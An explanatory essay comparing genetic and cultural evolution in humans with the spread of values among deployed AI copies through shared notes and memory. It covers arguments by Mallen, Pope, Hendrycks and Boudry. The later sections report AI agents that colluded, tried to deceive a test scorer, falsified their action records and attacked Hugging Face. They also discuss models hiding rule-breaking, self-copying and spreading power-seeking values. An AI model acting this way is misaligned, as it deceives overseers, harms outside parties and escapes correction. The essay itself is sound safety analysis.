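Family size seems to be partly heritable in modern populations. Collins and Page report that genes explained almost none of the differences in family size before birth rates began to fall, probably because selection had already removed most variants that affected it. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability was close to zero before the decline and as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during it. Most later estimates for countries with low birth rates lie between 0.2 and 0.4, although *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites one of about 0.15.

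The increase is likely because inherited differences in how much people want children, or how carefully they plan, matter more when people can choose. Twin studies also generally find that genes explain more of the variation than the family environment that siblings share. The increase fits poorly with Waring and Wood's ratio, because a major cultural change raised the share of the differences that genes explain.

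Selection is acting on some of these genetic differences in Iceland. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a polygenic score for schooling in 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, and counted their children in a nearly complete national genealogy. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer. The women averaged 2.84 children, so the effect was small. Time spent in education isn't the main explanation, because the effect was almost as large among women who left school after the compulsory ten years.

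People with higher scores also lived longer, so the oldest people who gave DNA had higher scores than their generation as a whole. Among people born since 1940, for whom this bias should be small, the average score fell by 0.012 standard deviations per decade. A calculation from the number and timing of births gave a fall of 0.010. Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component of schooling could be falling two or three times as fast, because the score captures only part of it. Even 0.010 per decade is 0.028 per generation, roughly ten times the fastest long-term change that Akbari and colleagues found. However, their averages over 10,000 years can hide short bursts of faster change.

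Cultural change was faster still. In a statement quoted by ZME Science, Kong's co-author Kari Stefansson pointed out that education levels had been rising for decades despite this selection.

The selection also depended on when Icelanders had children. If births to women aged 21 or younger are left out, women with high and low scores had the same number of children. Selection on the score could therefore largely stop if early motherhood became rare. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* gives another reason not to generalise from Iceland. In Estonia, selection on schooling itself ran in opposite directions in men and women. Researchers have found the same pattern in several Nordic countries.

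### Projections of a genetic rebound

The economists Collins and Page calculated how heritable family size might affect the world's population. Their model relies on the fact that the average child grows up in a larger family than the average woman has. Suppose five women have one child each and five have three. The women average two children, but 15 of the 20 children belong to the larger families, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. By the breeder's equation, with a heritability of 0.3, the next generation will average 0.15 more children than the last.

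The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would hover around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with their own rule and ran the projection to 2100:

| Projection for 2100 | United Nations assumption | Heritable family size |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
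| Population of Europe | 660 million | about 800 million |

The result depends on their assumption that the number of children per woman follows a Poisson distribution, a standard curve for counts of random events. With that curve, the average child's family is exactly one child larger than the average woman's. Apart from random variation, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation from any starting point. A country that averaged 1.8 children per woman in 1975 should have reached 2.3 by 2025, but fertility in most rich countries has stagnated or fallen. If selection has been pushing births up, other causes have so far outweighed it.

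Collins and Page accept that cultural change could speed up or slow down the rise. They describe a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which people copy a small-family way of life from each other and births fall. People who still want many children then make up a growing share of each generation, until births recover.

That recovery is less certain if the causes of low fertility keep changing. Suppose contraception first reduces births most among people who plan carefully, and expensive housing later reduces them most among people who want to live in cities. Genes that kept family size up in the first period may make no difference in the second. Selection would then have to start again with different variants, much as it does when the target in the lag model keeps changing direction.

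Communities that favour large families don't guarantee a rebound either, because some of their children leave. If women in such a community average four children, just over half of the children must keep to their parents' way of life for the community to grow. With three children per woman, about 70 per cent must. Parents also pass on this way of life through upbringing, so the community could grow without any genetic change.

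The timing of a rebound in fertility matters as much as whether it happens. *Long-term population projections* finds that, in scenarios that assume a return to replacement level, the population's eventual size is very sensitive to the year the return begins. At 1.5 children per woman, a generation born three generations from now would be about 36 per cent as large as today's, and one born ten generations from now about 3 per cent. Family size depends on many genetic variants that people already carry, so it could respond to selection faster than lactase persistence did, but the visible part of the spread of lactase persistence took 70 to 100 generations.

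## The view that values can spread among deployed AI systems faster than retraining

Some AI safety researchers worry that deployed AI systems could change faster than developers retrain them, much as culture changes faster than genes. Copies of a deployed model read notes, code and messages that other copies have written. If one copy acquired a harmful value and wrote it where others would read it, the value might spread through the whole deployment before the developer retrained the model.

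Proponents of this view state only parts of the comparison with genes and culture. In the table, "asserted" marks a parallel that at least one proponent draws, and "implied" marks one that the argument relies on but no proponent states.

| Human evolution | AI systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, which favours having descendants | Training, which favours the developer's objective | Asserted |
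| Desires that evolution gave people | Goals that a trained model ends up with | Asserted |
| Ideas that spread from person to person | Dispositions that spread between running systems | Asserted |
| Culture | Shared context, including long-term memory | Asserted |
| Genes | Weights | Implied |
| A human generation | A training or release cycle | Implied |
| Genetic lag | A developer's delay in correcting a value that has spread | Implied |

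The claim about speed depends on the implied parallels. The weakest is between a human generation and a release cycle, because a developer can choose to retrain sooner, while people have no such control over how fast they mature.

### Memes in capable minds

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for an idea, behaviour or style that passes from person to person within a culture. In *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if advanced AI systems were as full of memes as people are. He compared people to ships in the age of sail, and memes to the sailors. Whether merchants or pirates are sailing a ship is a better predictor of where it will go than the size of its hold. Similarly, the ideas a person has picked up may explain more of what they do than their genes, age and nutrition.

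If an AI system's objective depends on the memes it currently holds, training may not settle that objective, because it could change when the system encounters other memes. Kokotajlo expected the memes in deployment to be very different from those in training, because people will want AI systems to learn things from the world that nobody can list in advance. He also thought that safety methods that worked on a system too simple to hold complex ideas might fail on a more capable one.

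In the comments he described the scenario that worried him. At first there are only a few AI systems, which hold ordinary human ideas and seem well behaved. Companies then deploy many more, and different ideas flourish among AI systems than among people. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, had pointed out that this depends on how many similar systems there are. One powerful system surrounded by simple programs has nothing to exchange ideas with, but many similar systems could develop ideas of their own. Companies now run many copies of the same model, which is closer to Filan's second case.

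A third commenter objected that AI systems need not be memetic just because people are. Kokotajlo answered that he was raising a possibility, not claiming it was likely. The objection is weaker for today's language models, which learn from human writing and readily follow instructions and adopt styles from the text they are given. But a model that adopts a style for one conversation hasn't necessarily acquired a value it will act on elsewhere.

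In 2022 Kokotajlo coached a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme largely for newcomers to the field. Researchers already distinguished between the objective that training rewards and the one the trained model pursues. The team illustrated the difference with contraception, which lets people have sex without having descendants. They proposed a third, memetic objective, because ideas that are good at spreading can become common whether or not they serve the other two. A religion that opposes contraception may give its followers more descendants, while one that requires its clergy to be celibate gives them fewer.

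Memetics is contested, but the team's main point doesn't depend on it. Boyd and Richerson's models of culture lead to the same conclusion without requiring distinct cultural units.

The team also sketched a model of an AI that keeps encountering new strategies, while a process outside its control selects which one it follows. The AI's actions affect which strategies it encounters next, so two identical systems can end up behaving very differently. An AI with good aims might fall into harmful behaviour, and one with bad aims might stay harmless because it never encountered a harmful strategy. The team didn't specify how the selection works, so the model can't predict which outcome is more likely.

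### How a rare value could become common

Alex Mallen turned this general worry into a more specific argument in two posts for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) and *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026). The earlier post focuses on long-term memory, which lets an AI save information and reread it across many tasks, perhaps for as long as the model is in use. This memory could be a bank of notes, or just the codebases and workplace chats that many copies share. Mallen also counts frequent training on recent work as long-term memory, but that is a form of retraining.

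He expects developers to provide long-term memory because it is useful. For example, an AI that works on a large codebase for months needs to know why earlier copies wrote the code as they did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some support for this. Anthropic reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are doing more work in shared codebases, and thinks that interactions between agents could eventually outnumber those involving people.

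The argument starts with a model that behaves well at release in almost all circumstances. A harmful disposition may appear only when the AI has an unusually ambitious task in the real world, with far more computing power and influence within reach than in a test. If the disposition appears in a fraction *q* of responses, the chance that *n* independent test responses contain no example of it is

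(1 − q)ⁿ

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, illustrates how small *q* can be. The model sometimes broke rules to get round a technical obstacle. Anthropic's automated monitoring found that it was dishonest about this, or tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than two responses in a million. At a rate of two in a million, a set of 10,000 test responses would have a 98 per cent chance of containing no example, while ten million responses in ordinary use would contain about 20.

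Testers can improve these odds by choosing situations that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic also drew on its own staff's real use of the model. But the company accepts that an assessment can't cover every situation that may arise in use. Some of these situations may not exist at release. Mallen points out that testers could build an artificial memory bank as large as a real one, but could not reproduce the months in which earlier copies kept some memories and discarded others.

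Next, a copy has to record the disposition where others will read it. Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally comes to dislike how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds trivially, but now and then it leaves a note that makes later copies care more about AI welfare. Over time, such notes might produce a value strong enough to motivate the copies to take power from the developer. Mallen adds that the original complaint might be justified. An AI could also pass on a disposition unintentionally, if other copies continue a pattern they find in its work.

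The central step in the argument is that AIs with long-term goals have more reason to spread them. An AI that wants only to finish its current task has little reason to influence copies working on something else, but an AI with an aim that will take years needs other copies' help, so it has a reason to make them share the aim. Mallen therefore calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky". Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly argues that agents with ambitious goals are the most likely to recruit others, because such goals take more resources than one agent has.

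However, a model that has a reason to spread a value may not succeed. Copies will probably keep and reuse notes mainly because the notes help with the next task, so a shortcut that passes a test without solving the problem might spread better than a plan for the distant future. Training also selects among a model's tendencies, probably much more intensively than the reuse of notes does. If training has not produced a desire for power, a milder process would not obviously produce one.

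The best reply is that deployment gives an AI more reason to think about the long term, because a real project continues and later copies may work on it, while almost nothing it does in a training exercise matters once the exercise ends. Anderson leaves open whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones when agents try equally often to spread them. He notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 kept to the modest aim of getting the answers to their tests.

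Finally, the disposition has to become common while the weights stay the same. Suppose that each affected copy leads on average to *R* newly affected copies before the text it wrote drops out of use. Ten affected copies will then lead to

10 × Rⁿ

newly affected copies in round *n*. If a round takes a day and *R* is 1.5, this number passes half a million after 27 days. If *R* is 1.1, that takes about 114 days, by which time the developer may have released a new model. If *R* is 0.9, the chain dies out after affecting about 100 copies in all.

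Values could also spread without such a chain. Anderson points out that many copies may read the same codebase or website, so one piece of text could affect all of them at about the same time. An idea that persuades one person may not persuade another, because people differ in their genes and upbringing. Copies of one model have the same weights, so text that changes the behaviour of one is more likely to change the others.

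Mallen contrasts deployment-time spread with the more familiar worry that a model leaves training with hidden aims and pretends to share the developer's. Such a model would have to behave well in nearly every test, which takes considerable skill. A model with a rare disposition that the tests never trigger can pass them without pretending, so deployment-time spread could become dangerous in less capable models.

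### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 post for Redwood Research, Mallen called the risk "currently speculative". He knew of no clear examples, and it was uncertain whether values would spread through memory banks, shared text or frequent training. He thought research on countermeasures would be more useful later, because developers might build long-term memory in a very different form from the one researchers had tested. He also noted that the model starts out mostly well behaved, so the developer can nearly always reset it.

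By 2026 he considered the spread of values during deployment the most plausible way for current models to start working against their developers consistently and in many situations. He still thought this was "quite unlikely right now", because the models were unreliable and poor at acting stealthily and planning far ahead.

Mallen now had an example of a trait that had spread during use. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok had often called itself MechaHitler on X. He also saw signs that models could keep unauthorised copies of themselves running inside a company, and models had become better at finding security flaws. He expected the risk to grow as developers gave models more memory and access to more of a company's text. The Grok case is weak support for the central step of his argument, though, because that step is about long-term aims and the trait that spread was an offensive nickname.

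Mallen then looked for discussion of deployment-time spread in what companies had published about the risks of particular models. He found none in the documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. He named Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos as the only exception, but an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February 2026, also had a section on what limits the spread of misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

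In the Mythos report, Anthropic argues that misalignment would be unlikely to spread widely unnoticed, because copies of the model communicate mainly through text that employees or automated monitors can read. If a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, someone would probably come across it.

Mallen largely agrees about that model. But in the 2026 post for Redwood Research, he objects that Anthropic's overall risk assessment doesn't refer to this section and implicitly treats the model's motives at release as representative of its motives throughout its use. He wants companies to assess how stable those motives are, and to treat the spread of misalignment between copies as a separate route to harm.

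He also doubts that a clean record with earlier models should reassure anyone for long. The abilities he expects to make the spread possible improve from one model to the next, so the first serious case could follow a series of models that showed no sign of it. Anderson considers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report generally thoughtful but thinks it underestimates the chance that many copies will go wrong together.

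Mallen compares deployment-time spread with tests before release, not with the speed of retraining. A reader stated the lag most clearly in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, writing that if misalignment can develop after release, tests before release are "always going to be one step behind". The reader suggested also tracking the model's behaviour during use. Mallen had similarly proposed in 2025 that the tests be repeated throughout the deployment, though he warned that this takes substantial resources and that the testers may already be busy with the next model.

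### What repeated correction leaves behind

Developers who test and correct their models frequently may face a different problem. The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer and co-authors proposed the drift hypothesis, which holds that each correction removes the deviations a developer detects, so the undetected ones accumulate. "Drift" here means a gradual change in values, not genetic drift.

Suppose 100 small deviations appear each month and the developer finds and removes 95 of them. After a year, 60 remain. The developer's checks missed all 60, so running the same checks again might find nothing wrong. If the developer removed 99 a month, only 12 would remain after a year, but the number would still be growing.

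This calculation assumes that undetected deviations last. If the developer started afresh every six months, with new weights and none of the old notes, the first example would never have more than 30 undetected deviations at once. The calculation also treats all deviations as equally important. Checks probably miss small or harmless deviations more often than large ones, so the accumulation might not matter much.

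The problem is more serious if the surviving deviations also spread, because correction then acts as selection. Anderson argues that any process that removes groups of misbehaving agents will favour groups whose goals are more persistent and harder to notice. By the breeder's equation, such selection has a lasting effect only if the survivors' traits are heritable. A value stored only in notes would not be heritable if the developer deleted all the notes at each correction.

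### The premises that need evidence

This view depends on AI systems passing values to each other as well as text. To show that they do, researchers would have to find that a copy behaves differently in unrelated tasks after reading another copy's note, and then writes something that has the same effect on the next copy. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that ideas can pass between AI agents in this self-propagating way. But the researchers planted these ideas and refined them over many rounds to make them spread, so the result doesn't show how often such ideas would arise on their own.

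Dangerous values also have to spread well enough to keep *R* above one. In the same experiments, harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning made agents almost immune. This is evidence against the central step in Mallen's argument, at least for current models, though planted ideas may not behave like a long-term aim that an AI develops while working.

Another open question is how easily a developer who responds late can undo the spread. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that removing an established belief from a population of AI agents is harder than keeping it out. The finding concerns beliefs, but if it also applies to values, a late correction would need to be stronger than an early one.

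The claim about speed depends on how long a value takes to spread and how long developers take to notice and correct it. In the example where *R* is 1.5, a developer who stopped the spread on the tenth day would find fewer than 600 newly affected copies that day. A developer who waited three months for the next release might find the value in every copy it could reach. Retraining would then help only if it removed the value. Anderson says records of such incidents could instead enter the training data and strengthen the tendency in later models, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

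## The view that developers can keep up

Other researchers think that developers are in a much stronger position than natural selection was. Quintin Pope argued this in a 2023 essay that won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He was responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Some researchers expect this because of a similar jump in human history, when people developed farming, science and industry within about 10,000 years with little change in their brains.

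### One step per lifetime

Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned and build on it. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but almost everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies. Natural selection then slightly changes the species' genes, and the next generation starts learning again from nearly nothing.

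Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates, while natural selection takes one step. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, that is worth about 126,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

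None of these numbers was measured. The estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, even though selection acts on a whole population and many variants at once. The result also depends on the fraction passed on. If that fraction were one in ten million, culture would change only about 126 times faster than genes. Much of what children learn is what their parents already knew, which preserves culture without adding to it. Still, Pope's argument depends only on the gap being large, and even Perreault's measurements of artefacts suggest that culture changes tens of times faster than genes.

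Pope argues that developers don't train AI in this wasteful way. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, which changes the weights directly and keeps what the model has learned. They start each new flagship model from scratch, but use so much more computation than before that reusing the old run would save little. Researchers have tried putting a fast learner inside a slower one. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer one, a tiny ratio compared with a billion. Later work achieved almost the same performance with most or all of the inner learning removed.

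To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a car company that used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn almost nothing about their own cars from the resulting explosions.

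### Whether evolution is evidence at all

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that nobody understands the human jump well enough to dismiss the comparison. Animals already pass a great deal to their young without genes. The young imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which could support a lot of imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is odd that animals did not evolve to do it much earlier.

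Kulveit suggests that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution, when each idea began to spread, on average, to more than one new person. A small discovery might have been enough to start it. One commenter objected that without language, none of the other channels could carry general knowledge about the world. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of invention that could cause an abrupt change. His reply weakens Pope's explanation, but it isn't evidence that AI systems are about to make a similar discovery.

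Pope stated his side of this disagreement in terms of probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to make such jumps. The human case should then change the odds of *H* as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(jump | H) / P(jump | not H)

Pope thinks that the loss of learning at death made a human jump almost certain whether or not *H* is true. The probability of the jump is then close to 1 in both cases, so the jump doesn't change the odds of *H*. But if the jump had only a 50 per cent chance without a general tendency, it should double the odds of *H*. Kulveit's doubts about the cause are a reason to think the human case is at least weak evidence for *H*.

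The writer Zvi Mowshowitz challenges Pope's three conditions in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that an inner learner could arise by accident and wouldn't need to be billions of times stronger than the outer process. The outer process only has to be too weak to control it. He points out that natural selection never stopped acting on culture, and that it kept culture more aligned with reproduction when culture changed slowly. Monastic movements discouraged having children, but they stayed small. Today many more people live in cultures with very low birth rates.

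Pope answered that his conditions describe only what it would take to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism. That is a fair reading of his essay, but it does not rule out other ways an inner process could escape control.

### Long reasoning and lasting memory

Since Pope wrote, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer. They train these models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A commenter later asked whether very long reasoning on hard problems now meets Pope's three conditions.

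The reply pointed out two differences. Training can change a model's weights in response to the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection can't put what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. A model also begins each problem with whatever it learned about human values in earlier training, while an animal's brain starts nearly empty. However, the same commenter expected developers to move towards reasoning that isn't in human language, which could remove the first difference.

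Long reasoning reopens only part of the gap, because a model normally loses what it has worked out when the task ends. In Pope's account, animals also learned a great deal, but their learning did not last as human learning did. Memory that persists between tasks is therefore a closer parallel to culture than long reasoning is.

Suppose 100,000 copies of a model each complete 50 tasks a day for 90 days while the weights stay fixed. They complete 450 million tasks between two steps of the outer process. If one task in 10,000 leaves a note that later copies use, 45,000 notes accumulate. A model can therefore have almost no gap during training and a large one after release, although this count doesn't show that any of the notes would change a value.

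### What carries over to values

Pope wrote mainly about sudden gains in ability, but he also made a separate argument about values. Some researchers cite people's use of contraception as a case of a system that behaved well in training and badly in use. Pope replied that nobody trained modern people in the Stone Age and then released them into cities. Each brain learns from birth in its own surroundings, guided by pleasure, pain and prediction errors, none of which refers to the number of descendants. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two separate training runs on different data. Mowshowitz didn't find this reassuring, because developers also train each new model on new data with new methods.

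Pope's reply does little to rule out spread during deployment. He thought AI systems that keep refining their own training data were a riskier route to fast progress than ones that do AI research, because models get their values mostly from data and a feedback loop could carry them away from human values. He considered the risk manageable, partly because training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it more likely to act similarly in similar situations. Copies of a model that write notes for each other could create the same kind of loop without any training.

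### Powers that natural selection lacks

Whatever the size of the gap, a developer can correct a model much more precisely than selection can correct a species. Pope argues that access to a system's weights gives developers better control even if they don't understand how it works inside. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on an example, and then moves every weight in the direction that reduces it:

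new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in weight)

Here η is the step size. A few hundred examples of an unwanted behaviour can change billions of weights in a way that targets that behaviour. Natural selection acts only through the number of surviving offspring, and an animal may leave few offspring for many unrelated reasons.

Developers can also examine behaviour directly, by reading a model's conversations and testing it in situations it hasn't yet encountered. Selection, by contrast, can't act on a harmful tendency until it reduces the number of descendants people leave. A tendency that kills people only after their children have grown up may hardly be selected against.

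A correction to a model reaches the copies on the developer's own computers as soon as the developer switches them to the new weights, whereas even a strongly favoured allele takes many generations to become common. Developers can also restore an earlier version, while a population that has lost an allele can regain it only through a new mutation or migrants who carry it.

Restoring earlier weights may do little about a value that has spread through shared context, though, because the weights never changed. An older model helps only if the shared text affects it less. Clearing or editing the shared memory is more useful. Human societies have no equivalent, since no ruler has been able to erase a custom from everyone's memory overnight. Even Mallen grants that developers can nearly always reset a deployment.

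### When a reset isn't enough

A developer may not find every affected note. If each affected copy leads to *R* new ones per round and the developer removes a fraction *f* of the affected text, the spread returns to its previous level after

ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln R

rounds. With *R* at 1.5, removing 99 per cent of the text delays the spread by about 11 rounds, and removing 99.99 per cent delays it by about 23. If a round takes a day, even a very thorough clean-up might buy only a few weeks.

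To stop the spread for good, the developer has to bring *R* below 1, which means preventing more than a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of the transmissions, or more than a third if *R* is 1.5. Retraining could do this without making every copy immune, by making copies somewhat less likely to adopt the value or pass it on. A filter on shared notes could also prevent enough transmissions. Reducing transmission this much is much easier than finding and deleting every trace of the value.

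Some copies are outside the developer's control. Companies release some models with open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run. Thieves might also steal a model's weights, or an AI system might copy itself to another computer. Suppose these make up a fifth of all copies and the developer makes all the others immune. If copies read each other's text at random, *R* falls from 1.5 to 0.3 and the value dies out. But if the uncontrolled copies mostly read each other's text, *R* among them stays close to 1.5.

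Shared context can also outlast the model that wrote it. A developer can wipe its own memory bank, but it doesn't control customers' codebases or other websites. Deleting everything an affected copy wrote might destroy months of good work. If the developer keeps the work and can't tell which parts carry the value, the replacement model will read those parts too.

### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

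These powers matter only if people use them to keep AI systems well behaved. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will prevent this. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build different models, base new ones on old ones and copy those that succeed.

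Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, with or without conscious intent. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less careful rival tells its own only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies copy it or lose business. As companies hand over more decisions, AI systems gain influence over the design of their successors. He thinks millions or billions of AI generations could then pass within a human lifetime.

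This reverses the usual worry about lag, because selection on AI systems in Hendrycks's scenario is extremely fast but pushes them in a direction nobody wants. His definition of selfishness is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies it even to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Such behaviour could be dangerous, but it is very different from a drive to dominate.

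The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. But people decide which dogs breed, and they have mostly favoured friendly ones. A simple form of the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection doesn't require genes, illustrates the point:

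change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* measures the trait, *w* is the number of successors a system has, w̄ is the average of *w*, and copying is exact. If half of all AI systems are selfish, and selfish systems average 1.2 successors while unselfish systems average 0.8, the selfish share rises to 60 per cent in one generation. If developers and customers prefer unselfish systems, and the averages are reversed, the selfish share falls to 40 per cent. The equation is the same in both cases, so Lewontin's conditions don't determine which way AI will evolve.

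Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction. Current AI meets that definition because people decide which models to build and release. They add that competition can make a product safer when customers and regulators insist on it, as happened with aircraft. Breeders also don't need to understand what they are breeding. Farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though some of their potatoes turned out to be poisonous. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed lethal AI.

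In a summary of the paper *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) says companies rush to update chatbots that do things like encourage suicide. This is strong evidence that developers select against obvious misbehaviour that embarrasses them. It is weaker evidence that they select against misbehaviour that customers like or don't notice.

### Breeders, ecosystems and notes

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But they find the comparison with farm animals too comforting. As HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains, breeders selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control the animals, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems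 harder to control.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to edit code and send messages. Boudry is more persuasive on open weights. Müller and his co-authors argue that when many users modify and copy models, the result resembles an ecosystem. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers with different tastes also bred crops and dogs without any central plan. Users who choose which models to modify and copy are likewise breeding them, though some may breed for things that harm everyone else.

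Both sides agree that AI systems which copied themselves without human control would be dangerous. Boudry thinks this will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice. Attempts to destroy such systems would then favour the ones best at evading destruction, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no final winner. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that the danger is close. Boudry already supports the safety measures they propose.

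Control over reproduction also gives developers less control over models' values than the comparison with breeding suggests. Boudry and Friederich observe that AI developers borrow freely from each other, and that this horizontal transmission makes AI evolution less like standard natural selection. But a value would also spread between running systems by horizontal transmission. A developer can decide exactly which models to release and still have no control over which of their notes other copies reuse.

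Mallen's argument also does not depend on generations of blind selection, since he expects AIs to spread their long-term aims deliberately. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects to a related argument, that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself and seek power. He says it rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. His objection is a reason to doubt that such aims will arise, but breeding does not guarantee against aims that arise only after release.

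## Evidence that values pass between running AI systems

AI systems that read each other's text can pass on many things besides values. If one agent writes that a file is broken and another then avoids the file, the second agent has gained information, but its aims haven't changed. The table distinguishes four things that one running system can pass to another.

| What passes | Example | What would show it |
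|---|---|---|
| Information | A note that a test is broken | The reader uses the note in pursuit of an aim it already had |
| A tactic | A way of getting round the test | The reader uses a method that it would not have found by itself |
| A goal for the current task | A request to help other agents cheat | The reader works towards an end that its own task did not give it |
| A lasting value | A conviction that agents should protect each other from people | The reader acts on it in unrelated tasks, where nobody has asked it to |

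A copy of a model normally keeps nothing once its task ends, so a value could last only through saved notes. The value would count as lasting if it changed what the copy did in new settings for as long as the copy could read those notes.

At every level, researchers also need to know what the reader would have done without the text, since copies of one model may all do the same thing just because they face the same problem.

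### The Hugging Face incident

The fullest record of AI agents influencing each other comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Many of them found a way to communicate, and together they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, which is the main evidence of what they believed or wanted.

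An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck with such a task looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Late on 8 July, one agent posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

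Most early newcomers found the board while searching the same store for something else. The early growth therefore came from many copies reading the same text at about the same time, not from each agent recruiting the next.

### What the agents passed on

One of the most influential things that spread between the agents was a false belief that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, and any of them could have passed by submitting one.

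About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and told it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer accepted this and organised hundreds of agents to try to deceive a check that did not exist. In a random sample of 30 agents from the board, nine had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer.

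In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang cites this handover as evidence of cultural transmission between AI agents. The belief did pass from one agent to another, but other agents had drawn the same conclusion from the published paper about ExploitGym, so the newcomer might have reached it on its own. In any case, the newcomer already had the goal of passing its test, and the handover only gave it information about how to do so.

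Tactics also passed between agents, though it is often hard to tell copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent set up a mailbox. Within minutes a fourth agent inspected it and wrote that it would use "this new convention", which is the only clear case of copying in this sequence.

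The evidence of copying is better for a method agents used to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of which seem to be small tests. Three agents apparently falsified entries before the method became popular, but other agents did not adopt their versions. One of the three seems to have crashed its own run within half a minute. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the other two may have had little influence because they did not post a version that others could easily reuse. Posting the method would not have mattered if agents had mostly been inventing it for themselves.

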